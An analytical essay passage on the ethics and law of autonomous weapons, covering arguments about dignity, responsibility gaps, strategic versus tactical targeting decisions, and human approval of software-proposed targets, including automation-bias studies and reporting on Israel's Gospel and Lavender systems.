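Sparrow asked why so many people find the weapons disturbing even when they might be accurate. He started from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that whatever we do to people intentionally, even in war, must treat them as persons and not as mere parts of a situation. On this view, an attacker has a relationship with the enemy and acknowledges the facts about that person that make the attack permissible. If a robot makes the choice, there seems to be nobody who has that relationship with the enemy.

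Sparrow himself undermines this argument. Unless the robot is a moral agent, it seems more natural to regard it as a tool an officer uses to kill. The officer doesn't know who will die, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. If respect is possible in that case, it is hard to see why it should be impossible with an autonomous weapon.

Sparrow thinks the remaining issue is the meaning of the act. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for the dead person. Social convention partly determines what counts as mutilation, but the duty to respect the dead is more fundamental. Sparrow thinks sending a robot to kill people similarly expresses contempt by treating them like vermin, and he cites a survey that found strong public hostility to the idea. He concludes that this is enough to justify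 a ban, just as changing moral opinion led to earlier bans on chemical weapons and cluster munitions.

This is more candid than claiming that the wrong is obvious, but it makes the case depend on public feeling. If people grew used to the weapons, killing with them might stop expressing contempt, and the objection would fade. The survey is also ambiguous, since people may dislike the idea mainly because they expect the robots to malfunction. Sparrow calls disrespect the most plausible interpretation, but he would have better evidence if a survey found that most people still objected to a robot that made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

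### Whether mines and artillery are also wrong

Heller thinks the dignity argument would also condemn established weapons and practices. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range after a helicopter crew fires it at a sonar contact. CAPTOR, a Cold War mine, lay in deep water and fired a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. Soldiers have long fired into whole areas without aiming at anyone in particular. He says a bomber crew at 25,000 feet knows no more about the people below than an officer who launches an autonomous weapon.

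He also doubts that people attacked from a distance could tell whether a human or software chose the target. He finds nothing dignified about dying from a flamethrower or a badly aimed bullet.

Asaro had anticipated part of this in March. Gunners may not consciously target particular people, he said, but a human still makes a targeting decision and understands what the weapon is likely to do. Whether that answer succeeds depends on what dignity is supposed to require:

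| Requirement | Aimed artillery | Torpedo fired at a sonar contact | Anti-personnel mine | Autonomous weapon searching a wide area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker considers each victim as an individual | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A human judges that force is justified at that place and time | Passes | Mostly passes | Fails | Fails |
| A human chooses the kind of target and accepts responsibility | Passes | Passes | Doubtful | Passes |

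As Heller argues, the most demanding requirement would rule out most modern warfare. A well-designed autonomous weapon could meet the requirement of choosing a kind of target. Only the middle requirement would allow artillery but rule out autonomous weapons, and it would also rule out mines, which may explode years after anyone last considered who might step on them.

Several of the critics accept this. O'Connell hoped that a ban on autonomous killing would strengthen the prohibition on landmines. She also thought it might require states to refit intercontinental missiles so that a person could abort a strike in the minutes between launch and impact. Sparrow had written in 2007 that anti-personnel mines are immoral partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies. CAPTOR is a harder case for campaigners who want to leave existing naval weapons alone, because it stayed in place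 until a target came near, as a landmine does, and its targets were submarines with people aboard.

The middle requirement is therefore coherent, but it concerns a human's judgement of the situation more than the machine. A simple pressure plate violates it as much as advanced software does. Heller also argues that machines don't "decide" anything, because they carry out rules people have given them. Defenders of this version of the argument can agree and still object that the people who wrote the rules had not judged the case.

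Heller concedes that nobody can refute the purest form of the objection. If someone believes that death by machine is so degrading that avoiding it matters more than avoiding mistaken killings, evidence about accuracy is irrelevant. But few people hold this view regardless of how many mistaken killings it would allow. Sparrow himself writes that if the weapons killed fewer non-combatants, there would be a strong case for using them, whatever other ethical concerns remained.

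### Sparrow's search for someone to hold responsible

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that a just war requires someone to be responsible for every death, including those of enemy soldiers. This requirement would apply even if the weapon obeyed the law perfectly and committed no war crimes. Sparrow argued that without such responsibility we treat the enemy as vermin, and that relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why the person died. He added a practical concern that the laws of war would lose much of their force if there were nobody to prosecute.

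To test whether anyone could be responsible, Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombing a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine does this deliberately, not through a malfunction, for reasons such as the burden of guarding prisoners or revenge for other robots. If a human had done it, we would call it a war crime. He considers three candidates for the blame.

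The programmer is responsible if the programming was negligent. But the makers may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the buyer takes on the risk. If the machine learns from experience, it may do things its makers neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming them for those actions would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

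A commander who sends the weapon into battle accepts a risk, just as an artillery officer accepts that shells may land off target. Sparrow thinks this is a reasonable basis for holding commanders responsible for existing weapons. But he argues that the more a machine chooses its own targets, the less its orders determine what it does, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish an officer for the machine's choice.

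The machine could be responsible only if people could punish it. They could damage it or switch it off, but Sparrow thinks punishment requires suffering that we take as seriously as a human's. A machine capable of such suffering would be a moral person, and its death in battle would matter as much as a soldier's. The army would then lose its main reason for building the machine, which was to keep soldiers from being killed.

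There is also a practical reason not to treat machines as responsible persons. Blaming a weapon would help the people who built, bought and launched it avoid blame.

Sparrow compares the machines to child soldiers, whose commanders do not fully control them but who are too young to bear the blame. He concludes that using such weapons would be unfair either to the people they kill, because no one would answer for their deaths, or to the officer who had to take the blame.

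The argument is more persuasive about the imagined aircraft than about any weapon under discussion in 2014, because the aircraft has something like beliefs and values, which it revises, while a Harpy has a list of radar frequencies. Sparrow acknowledged in 2016 that his argument probably relied on a richer idea of autonomy than the one he was then using, and that some planned weapons would simply transmit their users' intentions.

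The step about the commander is open to doubt even for a more advanced weapon. We often hold people responsible for harm they could not predict in detail if they knowingly created the danger. In *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, Vincent Müller (2016) opposes a ban and wants legal standards that let courts allocate responsibility among manufacturers and users. He also thinks that a principle allowing no gaps in responsibility would be unworkable, since some deaths already occur for which no one is to blame.

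### Who would answer for one mistaken strike

Thilo Marauhn, a German law professor, gave the May meeting a simpler answer. He said responsibility attaches when a person launches the attack, because that person chose to use the weapon, however independently it behaves afterwards. Critics can reply that launching the attack hands the decision over to the weapon. The person who launches it is responsible for handing over the decision, but it is less clear that they are therefore responsible for what the weapon then does.

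A hypothetical strike shows where the two views differ. A commander sends an autonomous weapon to search a road for armoured troop carriers for two hours. It misclassifies an armoured ambulance as a troop carrier and destroys it, killing four medics. The legal result depends on what people knew at the time of the launch:

| What people knew | War crime by the commander | Liability of a superior | Responsibility of the state |
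|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knew the software could confuse the two vehicles | No | No | Possibly, if it tested the weapon badly |
| An engineer knew but told no one | No | No | Possibly, if a proper review would have found the fault |
| The commander had seen the weapon make this mistake before | Possibly, if recklessness is enough | Only if the commander committed a crime | Very probably |
| The commander wanted to destroy ambulances | Yes | Yes, if the superior should have known and did nothing | Yes |

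*Criminal intent* usually separates a war crime from a tragic accident. Heller explains that the treaty of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, while customary law sometimes accepts recklessness, meaning that the person knew the risk and took it anyway. A commander who had seen the weapon hit an ambulance before could hardly plead ignorance. But an honest mistake is a defence even if it was grossly negligent, so a pilot who sincerely mistook the ambulance for a tank would not be guilty either.

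The programmer's liability is less certain. Heller thinks a programmer who knew about such a fault could be guilty of aiding a war crime even if the officer who used the weapon was innocent. This is awkward because aiding a crime normally requires that somebody else committed one. At the ICRC's meeting, one participant argued that a programmer who deliberately designed a weapon to commit a war crime could be liable even for work done in peacetime, but others said it would be hard to identify and convict one person in a long chain of development.

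*Command responsibility* makes superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. It applies as usual when the commander who launched the weapon committed a crime. But it does not treat the weapon as a subordinate, so no superior is liable under it if no human committed a crime. Heyns pointed out that the doctrine currently covers only control over human beings. He expected accused officers to say "I was authorized; I have very little knowledge of these systems" and to blame whoever had evaluated the risks.

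Under *state responsibility*, a state answers for the wrongful acts of its armed forces even if no individual is found guilty. It may have to stop those acts and pay compensation. One speaker in March suggested that a state should be liable if it reviewed a weapon inadequately and better testing would have prevented the violation. Under that rule, the medics' families might have a claim even if everyone involved had acted in good faith. Heyns warned that states had rarely paid for breaches of the laws of war, and that holding a state liable does not serve all the purposes of punishing a person, such as retribution.

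Robin Geiss explains in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2016) that individual liability is the harder problem because legal systems usually base accountability on control or foreseeability, and greater autonomy reduces both. But according to the University of Glasgow School of Law's *UN Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in Geneva* (2016), an accountability gap is not inevitable, particularly for states.

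Marauhn's rule works well when the commander knew something, because the law judges people by what they knew when they acted. It helps least when nobody knew of the fault. The commander chose the road, the hours and the type of target, and all these choices may have been reasonable. The fatal error was misclassifying the ambulance, which no human did.

Heller replies that the same gap exists when a soldier makes an honest mistake, so critics need to show that autonomous weapons would produce more unpunishable errors than soldiers do. This is a good answer to the claim that war crimes would go unpunished, but it leaves out something Sparrow cared about. The pilot who mistook the ambulance for a tank can explain the mistake to investigators, face discipline for carelessness and apologise to the families. With the weapon, investigators might learn only that the match scored above a threshold.

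An autonomous weapon might in some ways make the facts easier to establish. Heyns expected such systems to record everything they did, and investigators could use the logs to find out who had set the target type and who had ignored a warning. They would then have to decide how to divide the responsibility. Peter Lee of the University of Portsmouth told the March meeting that if an autonomous weapon replaced a drone crew, the crew's moral responsibility would be added to that of everyone above them, from the squadron commander to the prime minister. Heyns feared that responsibility would instead disappear, because "if everyone is responsible, no one is responsible".

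Heller thinks that involving many people can also help prosecutors, since only one of them needs to have known about the danger. But it's possible that nobody knew. An army could reduce this problem by naming one officer who must understand the weapon's known errors and approve the conditions for its use. Ignorance of those errors would then be a failure of duty, though not necessarily a war crime. A related problem is whom to blame when people approve targets chosen by software.

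Governments later agreed on accountability as a guiding principle for these weapons. In *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, Esther Reed argues that they still need a way to assign it and notes that they have made little progress since. One way would be a duty to compensate victims regardless of fault. This would avoid Sparrow's dilemma about punishing an officer unfairly, because the state that chose to use the weapon would pay. But the medics' families would still be unable to point to a person who had decided that the ambulance was a target.

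## Tactical and strategic decisions in military targeting

In the last example, the weapon destroyed the medics' ambulance after a commander had decided that armoured troop carriers on that road were worth attacking. Somebody more senior had probably decided that the road mattered. Little of the 2014 debate was about these earlier decisions. At the ICRC's meeting in March, participants discussed whether software could tell soldiers from civilians, weigh the expected harm and call off an attack. These are tactical questions, which arise once a weapon has found a possible target.

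Heather Roff (2014), in *The Strategic Robot Problem*, argued that the debate had neglected how armies come to have targets at all. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Armies set military objectives, and so identify potential targets, through a planning process. Anyone judging autonomous weapons has to look at that process.
2. Making target lists in this way is inherently strategic.
3. Handing the task to a machine undermines the existing structures of command and control, and makes humans redundant.
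4. Armies therefore have both prudential and moral reasons for caution in the race for more autonomy.

Roff presents this as an additional problem, because even a machine that never mistook civilians for soldiers could be the wrong thing to put in charge of the target list. Whether the argument succeeds depends on what "strategic" means and on how much of the list-making a machine would take over.

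### Three levels of decision

Armed forces usually distinguish three levels of command, which the infographic *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020) sets out for diplomats. *Strategic* command turns a political aim into military objectives. *Operational* command turns those objectives into concrete tasks for the forces in a campaign. *Tactical* command directs the particular units and weapons that carry out those tasks. The terms come from Western doctrine, but most major armed forces recognise the same levels.

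Suppose a government wants to stop the invasion of an ally. At the strategic level, it decides to cut the invading army off from its reinforcements. At the operational level, the campaign commander decides to halt military trains for ten days. At the tactical level, a squadron attacks at two in the morning, bombing a power station that supplies the railway.

A decision's level depends on its purpose, and the rank of the person making it is only a rough guide. A president sometimes approves a strike on a single building because it could bring another country into the war. Legal limits also apply above the tactical level. Political leaders must respect the UN Charter's limits on going to war, and the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions cover objectives and target lists as well as the moment of attack. A staff that lists a purely civilian power station as a target has therefore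 already made a mistake under those rules, even if no attack has begun.

### From a war aim to a power station

The American rules for this work during the Geneva talks were in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Targeting* (2013), published on 31 January of that year. They describe a targeting cycle of six phases, which can overlap. If the power station supplied both the railway and a city, it would go through them roughly like this:

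1. *End state and commander's objectives.* National leaders set the aims of the war. The joint force commander, who leads the forces of all the services in the operation, turns them into objectives with measurable results, such as ten days without military trains. This phase connects the strategic level to the operational one.
2. *Target development and prioritisation.* Analysts look for systems that the enemy's army depends on, and find that it depends on trains and the trains on electricity. They work down from the power system to the station, and from the station to its transformers. They estimate its spare capacity and how long repairs would take. Intelligence specialists then check the facts, and a board checks that an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law. If it approves, the station joins a target list, possibly with restrictions such as "not in daytime".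 This is mostly operational work.
3. *Capabilities analysis.* Specialists compare ways of stopping the station, including non-lethal ones such as a cyberattack. They estimate the civilian harm from each, and may consider what it would cost to rebuild the station after the war. They recommend an option to the commander, still at the operational level.
4. *Commander's decision and force assignment.* The draft list usually contains more targets than the available forces can attack, so the staff draw a line below which a target will probably have to wait. The joint force commander approves or changes the list. Because the city needs the station too, it may count as a "sensitive target", which requires approval from the president or the secretary of defense.
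5. *Mission planning and force execution.* A squadron plans the route and timing, the staff check that the station still matters to the objectives, and a pilot releases the bombs. These decisions are mainly tactical.
6. *Assessment.* Analysts work out what happened to the transformers, to the station and to the power system as a whole. Commanders then judge whether the trains have stopped, and whether to attack again. Assessment takes place at all three levels.

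The choice of the station is spread over several phases. Analysts probably make the choice with the largest consequences for the city in the second phase, when they decide to stop the trains by cutting electric power. People in later phases can reject the station, but the file they receive already describes it as a target.

The targets on a list also depend on one another. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that removing one seemingly isolated target can make a whole list ineffective. If two power stations supply a city's railway, bombing only one would cut power to part of the city but leave the trains running. The link between the two targets isn't visible to a pilot over either station or through a weapon's camera.

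Some targets appear too late for so much planning, and US forces use a shorter cycle of six steps for them: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose the enemy restores power to the railway with a mobile transformer on a wagon. Sensors *find* an unusual wagon, and analysts *fix* its identity and position. They *track* it while the staff *target* it, which means checking the law and the commander's restrictions, estimating civilian harm, choosing a weapon and obtaining approval. An aircraft *engages* the wagon, and the staff *assess* the damage. A planned strike goes through the same steps during the fifth phase, mostly to confirm what people have already decided.

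The shorter targeting cycle is fast because people make as many decisions as possible beforehand. The joint force commander can declare a kind of target "time-sensitive", meaning that it is worth diverting forces to attack it. An officer on the scene who knows the commander's priorities can then act without a long consultation. Commanders therefore already delegate by describing a kind of target, such as mobile transformers, and leaving subordinates to find a particular one.

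This makes the autonomous weapon look less novel than many critics suggest, but a subordinate can do more than match a target to a description. An officer who finds the wagon might ask whether attacking it is still urgent, since the trains have switched to diesel.

*The Current Targeting Process* (Pratzner, 2015) describes equal demands to speed up the targeting cycle and to slow it down. Pratzner, who had worked in targeting for 17 years and had once commanded the US Air Force's targeting centre, recalls that in every planning effort the professionals wanted more time. Pratzner calls it unnerving that artificial intelligence might reduce the need for people in the loop, but concludes that targeting is, for now, "a human activity".

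### Three ways to divide the work

A machine could enter this process at several points. With the same railway and the same power supply, three arrangements are possible:

| Arrangement | What people decide | What the machine decides | A typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine executes a human list | This power station is a target | The flight path and the exact moment of impact | The station stopped supplying the railway after people listed it |
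| The machine finds instances of a human-defined class | Substations that supply the railway are targets | Which substations to hit, where and when | It hits a substation that supplies only a hospital |
| The machine proposes the classes | Reinforcements must not reach the front | Electric power is the thing to attack | It finds an efficient way to stop the trains that leaves a city without heating in winter |

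A machine that attacks only the targets on a list drawn up by people leaves the planners almost all of their decisions. Like an ordinary cruise missile, it isn't an autonomous weapon, because a person has selected the target. It can still hit the wrong thing if the facts change after launch, as in the mobile headquarters example.

Harpy finds instances of a class of target, in its case radars. Substations are harder because the weapon would have to distinguish them by function as well as appearance. The Joint Chiefs separate a target's physical characteristics, such as its shape and heat, from its functional ones, meaning what it does for the enemy. Sensors can detect the physical characteristics, but the functional ones are often difficult to discern, and analysts have to infer them from other facts. A camera can establish that something is a substation, but learning that it supplies the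 railway and not the hospital takes a map of the grid. Planners could load such a map into the weapon with the right substations marked, but that would be more or less the same as giving it a list of specific targets.

Autonomous weapons may also destroy more targets than the commander intended. Suppose that 12 substations supply the railway and that losing any three would stop the trains. The commander launches 12 weapons, expecting the enemy to shoot down most of them. The air defences fail, each weapon hits a different substation, and the city loses power for months. Each strike matched the commander's description, but nobody had made the operational decision to destroy the whole network.

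An air force with pilots could make the same mistake, though its staff would have a chance to call back the later aircraft. A cap on the total number of strikes would also work if the weapons could share data on what they had hit. Careful planners can manage the problem if they have thought of it, but it is easy to miss when lawyers and engineers examine a weapon one attack at a time.

A machine that proposes the classes of target receives only the objective. It might compare electric power with bridges, fuel depots and signal boxes, and recommend whichever would stop the trains soonest. This could be an improvement, because software that searched the whole rail network might find a junction that planners had overlooked. Striking that junction instead of the power supply could spare the city a blackout.

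But the comparison involves more than railway engineering. Somebody has to decide how much civilian hardship ten days without trains would justify, whether the ally will need the power station after the war, and how other governments will react. Rules could stop the machine from proposing train drivers' homes, but they would help less with lawful targets that were unwise to attack. For those, it matters whether people examine the proposals or the machine passes them straight to the weapons. Armies have since used software in real wars to propose targets, which people then formally approved.

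### The policy loop and the firing loop

The usual labels don't distinguish between these arrangements. "Out of the loop" describes both a landmine and a machine that works out for itself whom to fight. An early 2016 article in The Conversation proposed separating the *firing loop*, which covers selecting and engaging a target, from the *policy loop*, which comes earlier and covers making the rules that the weapon follows when it fires.

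People can be in, on or out of either the tactical or the strategic loop. According to the article, a Patriot battery has humans in both, because programmers enter its targeting rules and an operator presses a button to confirm each shot. Phalanx follows rules set by people while an operator supervises the firing. A mine also follows a rule set by people, but nobody can stop it from exploding.

A debate at the World Economic Forum in Switzerland prompted the article. Roger Carr, the chairman of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, warned there against letting a machine choose "who to fight, how to fight and where to fight". The article interprets this as an objection to machines that devise their own targeting rules. It recommends keeping humans in both the firing and policy loops where the pace of battle permits. It accepts some exceptions for firing, such as anti-tank mines, but calls for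 a complete ban on removing humans from the policy loop.

The distinction between tactical and strategic decisions is a useful correction to a debate that had concentrated on the decision to fire. In the railway example, a weapon that searches for substations makes a tactical decision, while a machine that chooses electric power as the target makes a strategic one.

The line is less sharp than it looks, however. If a commander approved the rule "attack infrastructure that supports the enemy's army", a human would nominally be in the policy loop. But the rule covers power stations, bridges, dairies that feed the troops and much else, so the machine would make most of the policy by interpreting it. Machine learning also blurs the line, because a profile that software learns from images may differ from the rule the commander approved.

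### Control spread along the chain of command

The obvious reply to Roff is that nobody designs an autonomous weapon to replace the highest levels of command. None of the weapons the diplomats discussed in 2014 was designed for that. Harpy and Brimstone, for example, do not choose the aims of a war or rank target systems. But CNAS (2016), in an essay on the ethics of autonomous weapons, listed "operational systems" as a category beside munitions and platforms, so specialists were thinking about more than missiles and vehicles.

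Many officials and scholars hold that human decisions at higher levels already provide much of the control that people want. According to Wareham, the US delegation told the May meeting that US policy requires appropriate human judgement over the full range of activities involved in developing and using the weapons. The Dutch government took what scholars call the "wider loop" approach, in which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, includes the design of a weapon and the decision to activate it among the points where people can exercise control.

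The Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* describes a hypothetical strike in which an autonomous weapon kills six non-combatants. In the scenario, the public asks whether the operator was in control. The article argues that this is the wrong question because it leaves out the weapon's designers and the campaign planner who brought the weapon into the area and authorised it to strike in remote places.

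Merel Ekelhof, who discussed targeting with more than 50 practitioners, supplied the best evidence for this view. Her 2018 post for the ICRC's law blog, *Autonomous weapons*, follows an F-16 pilot ordered to bomb a military compound with satellite-guided bombs. Before take-off the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim points, an estimate of civilian harm, a recommended mix of weapons and a forecast of cloud and heavy rain.

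The pilot flies to the area and never sees the compound. A computer suggests when to release the bombs, the pilot presses a switch, and the bombs steer themselves to the coordinates. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or analyse the law. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander did that work days or hours earlier, some of them before anyone had considered which weapon to use.

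Ekelhof concludes that control in modern targeting is distributed among many people at different stages, and that the pilot's part can be small. It is therefore more useful to ask how the military organisation controls its critical decisions than how the operator controls the weapon. Ekelhof (2019) adds in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* that meaningful human control, the standard that campaigners favour, is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

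This is a convincing description of air warfare, and it shows that having a person press the switch doesn't guarantee human judgement. But it doesn't follow that a chain of command with enough people in it can do without a human decision about the particular target. In Ekelhof's example, people had examined the compound and approved it. If software had picked the compound after take-off, the chain would have contained just as many people, but none of them would have judged whether attacking it was lawful. The F-16 case therefore supports weapons that attack targets from a list approved by people much better than it supports weapons that search for their own targets.

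Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) call the Dutch approach overly permissive. In May 2014, Nash had insisted that commanders must make case-by-case judgements about individual attacks, and ICRAC had argued that when a person launches an autonomous weapon, "the final decision by a human is not in fact the final decision". The power station example illustrates their concern, since a commander might plan a campaign against the railway carefully and still not know which substation a weapon would find.

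Tim McFarland's *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* separates the direct handling of a weapon, such as assessing a target and pulling a trigger, from broader controls such as strategic goals, rules of engagement and the vetting of targets. Autonomy mainly displaces direct handling. The law doesn't prescribe how much direct handling people must do, but they keep their legal duties, and each of them needs enough information about the attack, and enough influence over the weapon, to carry those duties out. On this view, good decisions at higher levels can't make up for leaving a lower-ranking officer with a duty to cancel an unlawful attack and no means of doing so.

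Distributed control can also fail without any autonomous weapon. In 1999, during NATO's war with Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said its planners had meant to strike a Yugoslav arms agency but had the wrong location for it. The bombs hit the coordinates they were given. Each later participant relied on the work of earlier ones, and the crew had no reason to question the coordinates.

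### Small strikes with large consequences

The embassy bombing also set off a diplomatic crisis between the United States and China. Critics' other reason for rejecting a neat division between strategy for people and tactics for machines is that one tactical act can change the course of a war. The Joint Chiefs' procedure for sensitive targets exists for the same reason. National leaders review strikes that might kill many civilians, spread chemical or radioactive contamination, turn public opinion or cause trouble with neighbouring states.

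That review is possible only if people know the specific target in advance. Suppose one of the 12 substations also supplies a neutral country across the border. If planners had put it on a target list, somebody would probably have noticed and asked the president. But if a weapon finds it by searching for substations, nobody asks. Sensible planners would mark the border area as forbidden, but they would have to foresee the problem, and a substation 100 kilometres from the border might supply the neighbour too.

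Defenders of autonomous weapons can answer that soldiers and pilots also cause strategic disasters through tactical mistakes, and that armies manage this risk with training and restrictions. This is a fair answer for single mistakes, but every weapon with the same software may make the same error at the same time.

Some critics also worried about how autonomous weapons would affect the decision to go to war. ICRAC accepted Nils Melzer's point that autonomous weapons would leave the law unchanged, but replied that the weapons could make force easier to use in practice, since they put no soldiers at risk, provoke less discontent at home and suit covert operations. Roff (2015), in *Lethal autonomous weapons and jus ad bellum proportionality*, argued that even a defensive war against an unjust aggressor would be impermissible if the defender fought it with autonomous weapons, because their use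 would make a peaceful settlement harder.

That conclusion is hard to accept for a country facing conquest, which may have no prospect of a settlement worth protecting. The argument is also about how people would behave if they had the weapons, so it is separate from the Strategic Robot Problem, which is about what the machines would take over.

### Which version of Roff's argument holds

The Strategic Robot Problem has little force against the weapons of 2014. An officer who programs Harpy with a set of radar frequencies has already decided that those radars are targets. Other objections to Harpy may succeed, but this one applies only to a weapon that can draw up its own target list, which Harpy cannot do.

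The argument is largely right about a machine that receives an objective and produces the targets, though "inherently strategic" is an exaggeration. Much of the work of making a target list is measuring transformers and checking coordinates, which software could do without deciding how to fight the war. The strategic part is choosing to attack electric power rather than bridges or fuel, because that choice determines which civilians will suffer for the war aim and how much.

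The claim that humans would become redundant needs more qualification, because they would still decide what the war was for and could still reject what the machine proposed. A defender of such systems might add that commanders have never known every target personally. Pratzner records that about 120 people from the Air Force's targeting centre worked on the air operation over Libya in 2011. If software replaced most of them, the commander would still approve a list of targets drawn up at a lower level.

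But the staff also check the list they produce. In the American cycle, one group develops a target, intelligence specialists from other organisations vote on whether the facts are right, and a board checks the target against the law and the commander's guidance. These groups can disagree, and an officer can refuse to sign. If one program developed, checked and ranked the targets, an error in its information about the power grid could pass through all three stages unnoticed. The damage to command comes from losing these independent checks. An army could prevent some of that damage by keeping people, or at least separately built software, at each stage.

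The Joint Chiefs also want a record of the reasoning that connects each strike to the commander's objectives, so that the people who carry it out understand its purpose. In 2014 it was reasonable to doubt that a machine could supply one. Language models can now write a fluent justification for almost any target, so the lack of a record is a weaker objection to autonomous weapons than it was. But a commander who can't test the justification against other evidence has to take it on trust, much as the F-16 pilot in the cloud trusted coordinates from elsewhere.

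A machine therefore takes over a strategic decision only when people give it a goal and leave it to work out what may be attacked to reach that goal. Whether this happens depends on the orders as much as on the technology. A weapon ordered to attack "these three substations" makes no choice of target. If ordered to attack "substations that supply the railway", it makes tactical choices, which may add up to an operational one if there are enough weapons. If ordered to attack "whatever keeps the enemy's army moving", the same weapon would be making a strategic decision, provided that its software could interpret the order.

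An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests how one might apply this. It treats human control as all the structures that people create to manage war, and a weapon as impermissible if it doesn't fit within them. For the power station, a superior could ask the commander before launch what kinds of objects the weapons will attack, roughly how many, and what will happen to the city if every attack succeeds, since a commander who can't answer has left part of the campaign plan to the machine.

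## Human approval of targets chosen by software

Commanders can have the final say over a list of targets while knowing little about the targets themselves. Israel and the United States, among others, now use *decision-support systems*, software that proposes or ranks targets for a human to approve. Officials defend the software by saying that a human stays in the loop, and these systems don't count as autonomous weapons under most definitions, because nothing fires until a person agrees. But that person may spend an afternoon studying satellite images or only glance at a screen. Sharkey and Brehm complained in 2014 that being "in the loop" could mean as little as pressing a button.

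### Sharkey's five levels

At the ICRC's meeting in March 2014, Noel Sharkey proposed a scale that measures what the human does instead of how autonomous the machine is:

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Acceptable, if the working conditions allow proper thought |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a human chooses which to attack | Acceptable, on the same condition |
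| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve it | Possibly acceptable, if there is enough time to deliberate |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a human has a limited time to veto the attack | Unacceptable risk of mishap |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without a human | Unacceptable risk of mishap |

Sharkey wanted a human involved partly as a safeguard against malfunctions. Coding errors, jamming and decoys can make a computer behave strangely, and a person who notices can stop it. But the person has to be thinking. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey (2018) based the scale on the psychology of reasoning. People handle routine tasks with fast, automatic reasoning, which tends to suppress doubt and overlook missing evidence. Deliberate reasoning is slower and takes effort. At level 3, the program offers one answer and the human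 has to find a reason to reject it, which is hard if everything on the screen supports that answer. At level 4, the attack goes ahead if the human does nothing.

The levels are less distinct in practice. An officer who must pick five targets from a list of 40 has to compare them. If superiors expect the officer to approve nearly all 40, the work is level 3 repeated 40 times. An officer at level 3 whose superiors treat every delay as a failure is not much better off than one at level 4.

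Sharkey also thought that defences such as Phalanx might be an acceptable exception when used against military objects, because people watch them constantly and can shut them down. This is sensible, because a weak human check matters less when the machine is shooting at missiles over open sea. But a crew with seconds to stop an automatic gun is at level 4, so the level alone doesn't determine whether a system is acceptable.

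### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine did not report it, or to follow its bad advice even when they have better evidence.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested both errors with 80 students who monitored gauges in a simulated flight. Some also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told them that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those who had only the gauges. When the aid gave advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it in about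 65 per cent of cases.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to targeting in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*. Across two experiments, 558 participants briefly saw a series of images, each marked as an enemy or a civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it was an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot then gave its opinion, which was in fact random, and participants could change their minds. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Accuracy fell from about 70 per cent for first answers to about 50 per cent for final answers.

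Participants in that experiment could not look again, so deferring to a confident adviser was not foolish. They also weren't trained for the job. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested trained people who could look again. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All the doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, but for half of them the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, while those given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent.

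None of these studies tested officers approving real strikes, where error rates would surely be different. Officers may be more careful when lives depend on the answer, or less careful after reviewing two hundred files in a day. Even so, a human reviewer cannot be treated as an independent safeguard, because wrong advice lowered the doctors' scores even though they were competent to diagnose the cases and had over 12 minutes for each.

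### Israel's systems in Gaza

The Israeli army has confirmed using one such system, the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack. In November 2023 the army said that the system used automatic tools to produce targets quickly, and that the aim was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the identification made by a person.

Most of what outsiders know about another system, Lavender, comes from unnamed officers. Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. They said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system about 90 per cent accurate. The army then allowed officers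 to adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and adding nothing but a stamp of approval.

The army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it was lawful.

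Some of this dispute is about words, since software that combines intelligence on a person and produces a score could fit either description. The disagreement about checks is more serious. Officers could spend 20 seconds on an independent examination that the rules require, so the army's denial doesn't refute the account of how people worked. But six people may not have seen how the whole army worked, and neither the officers nor the army has produced records of review times.

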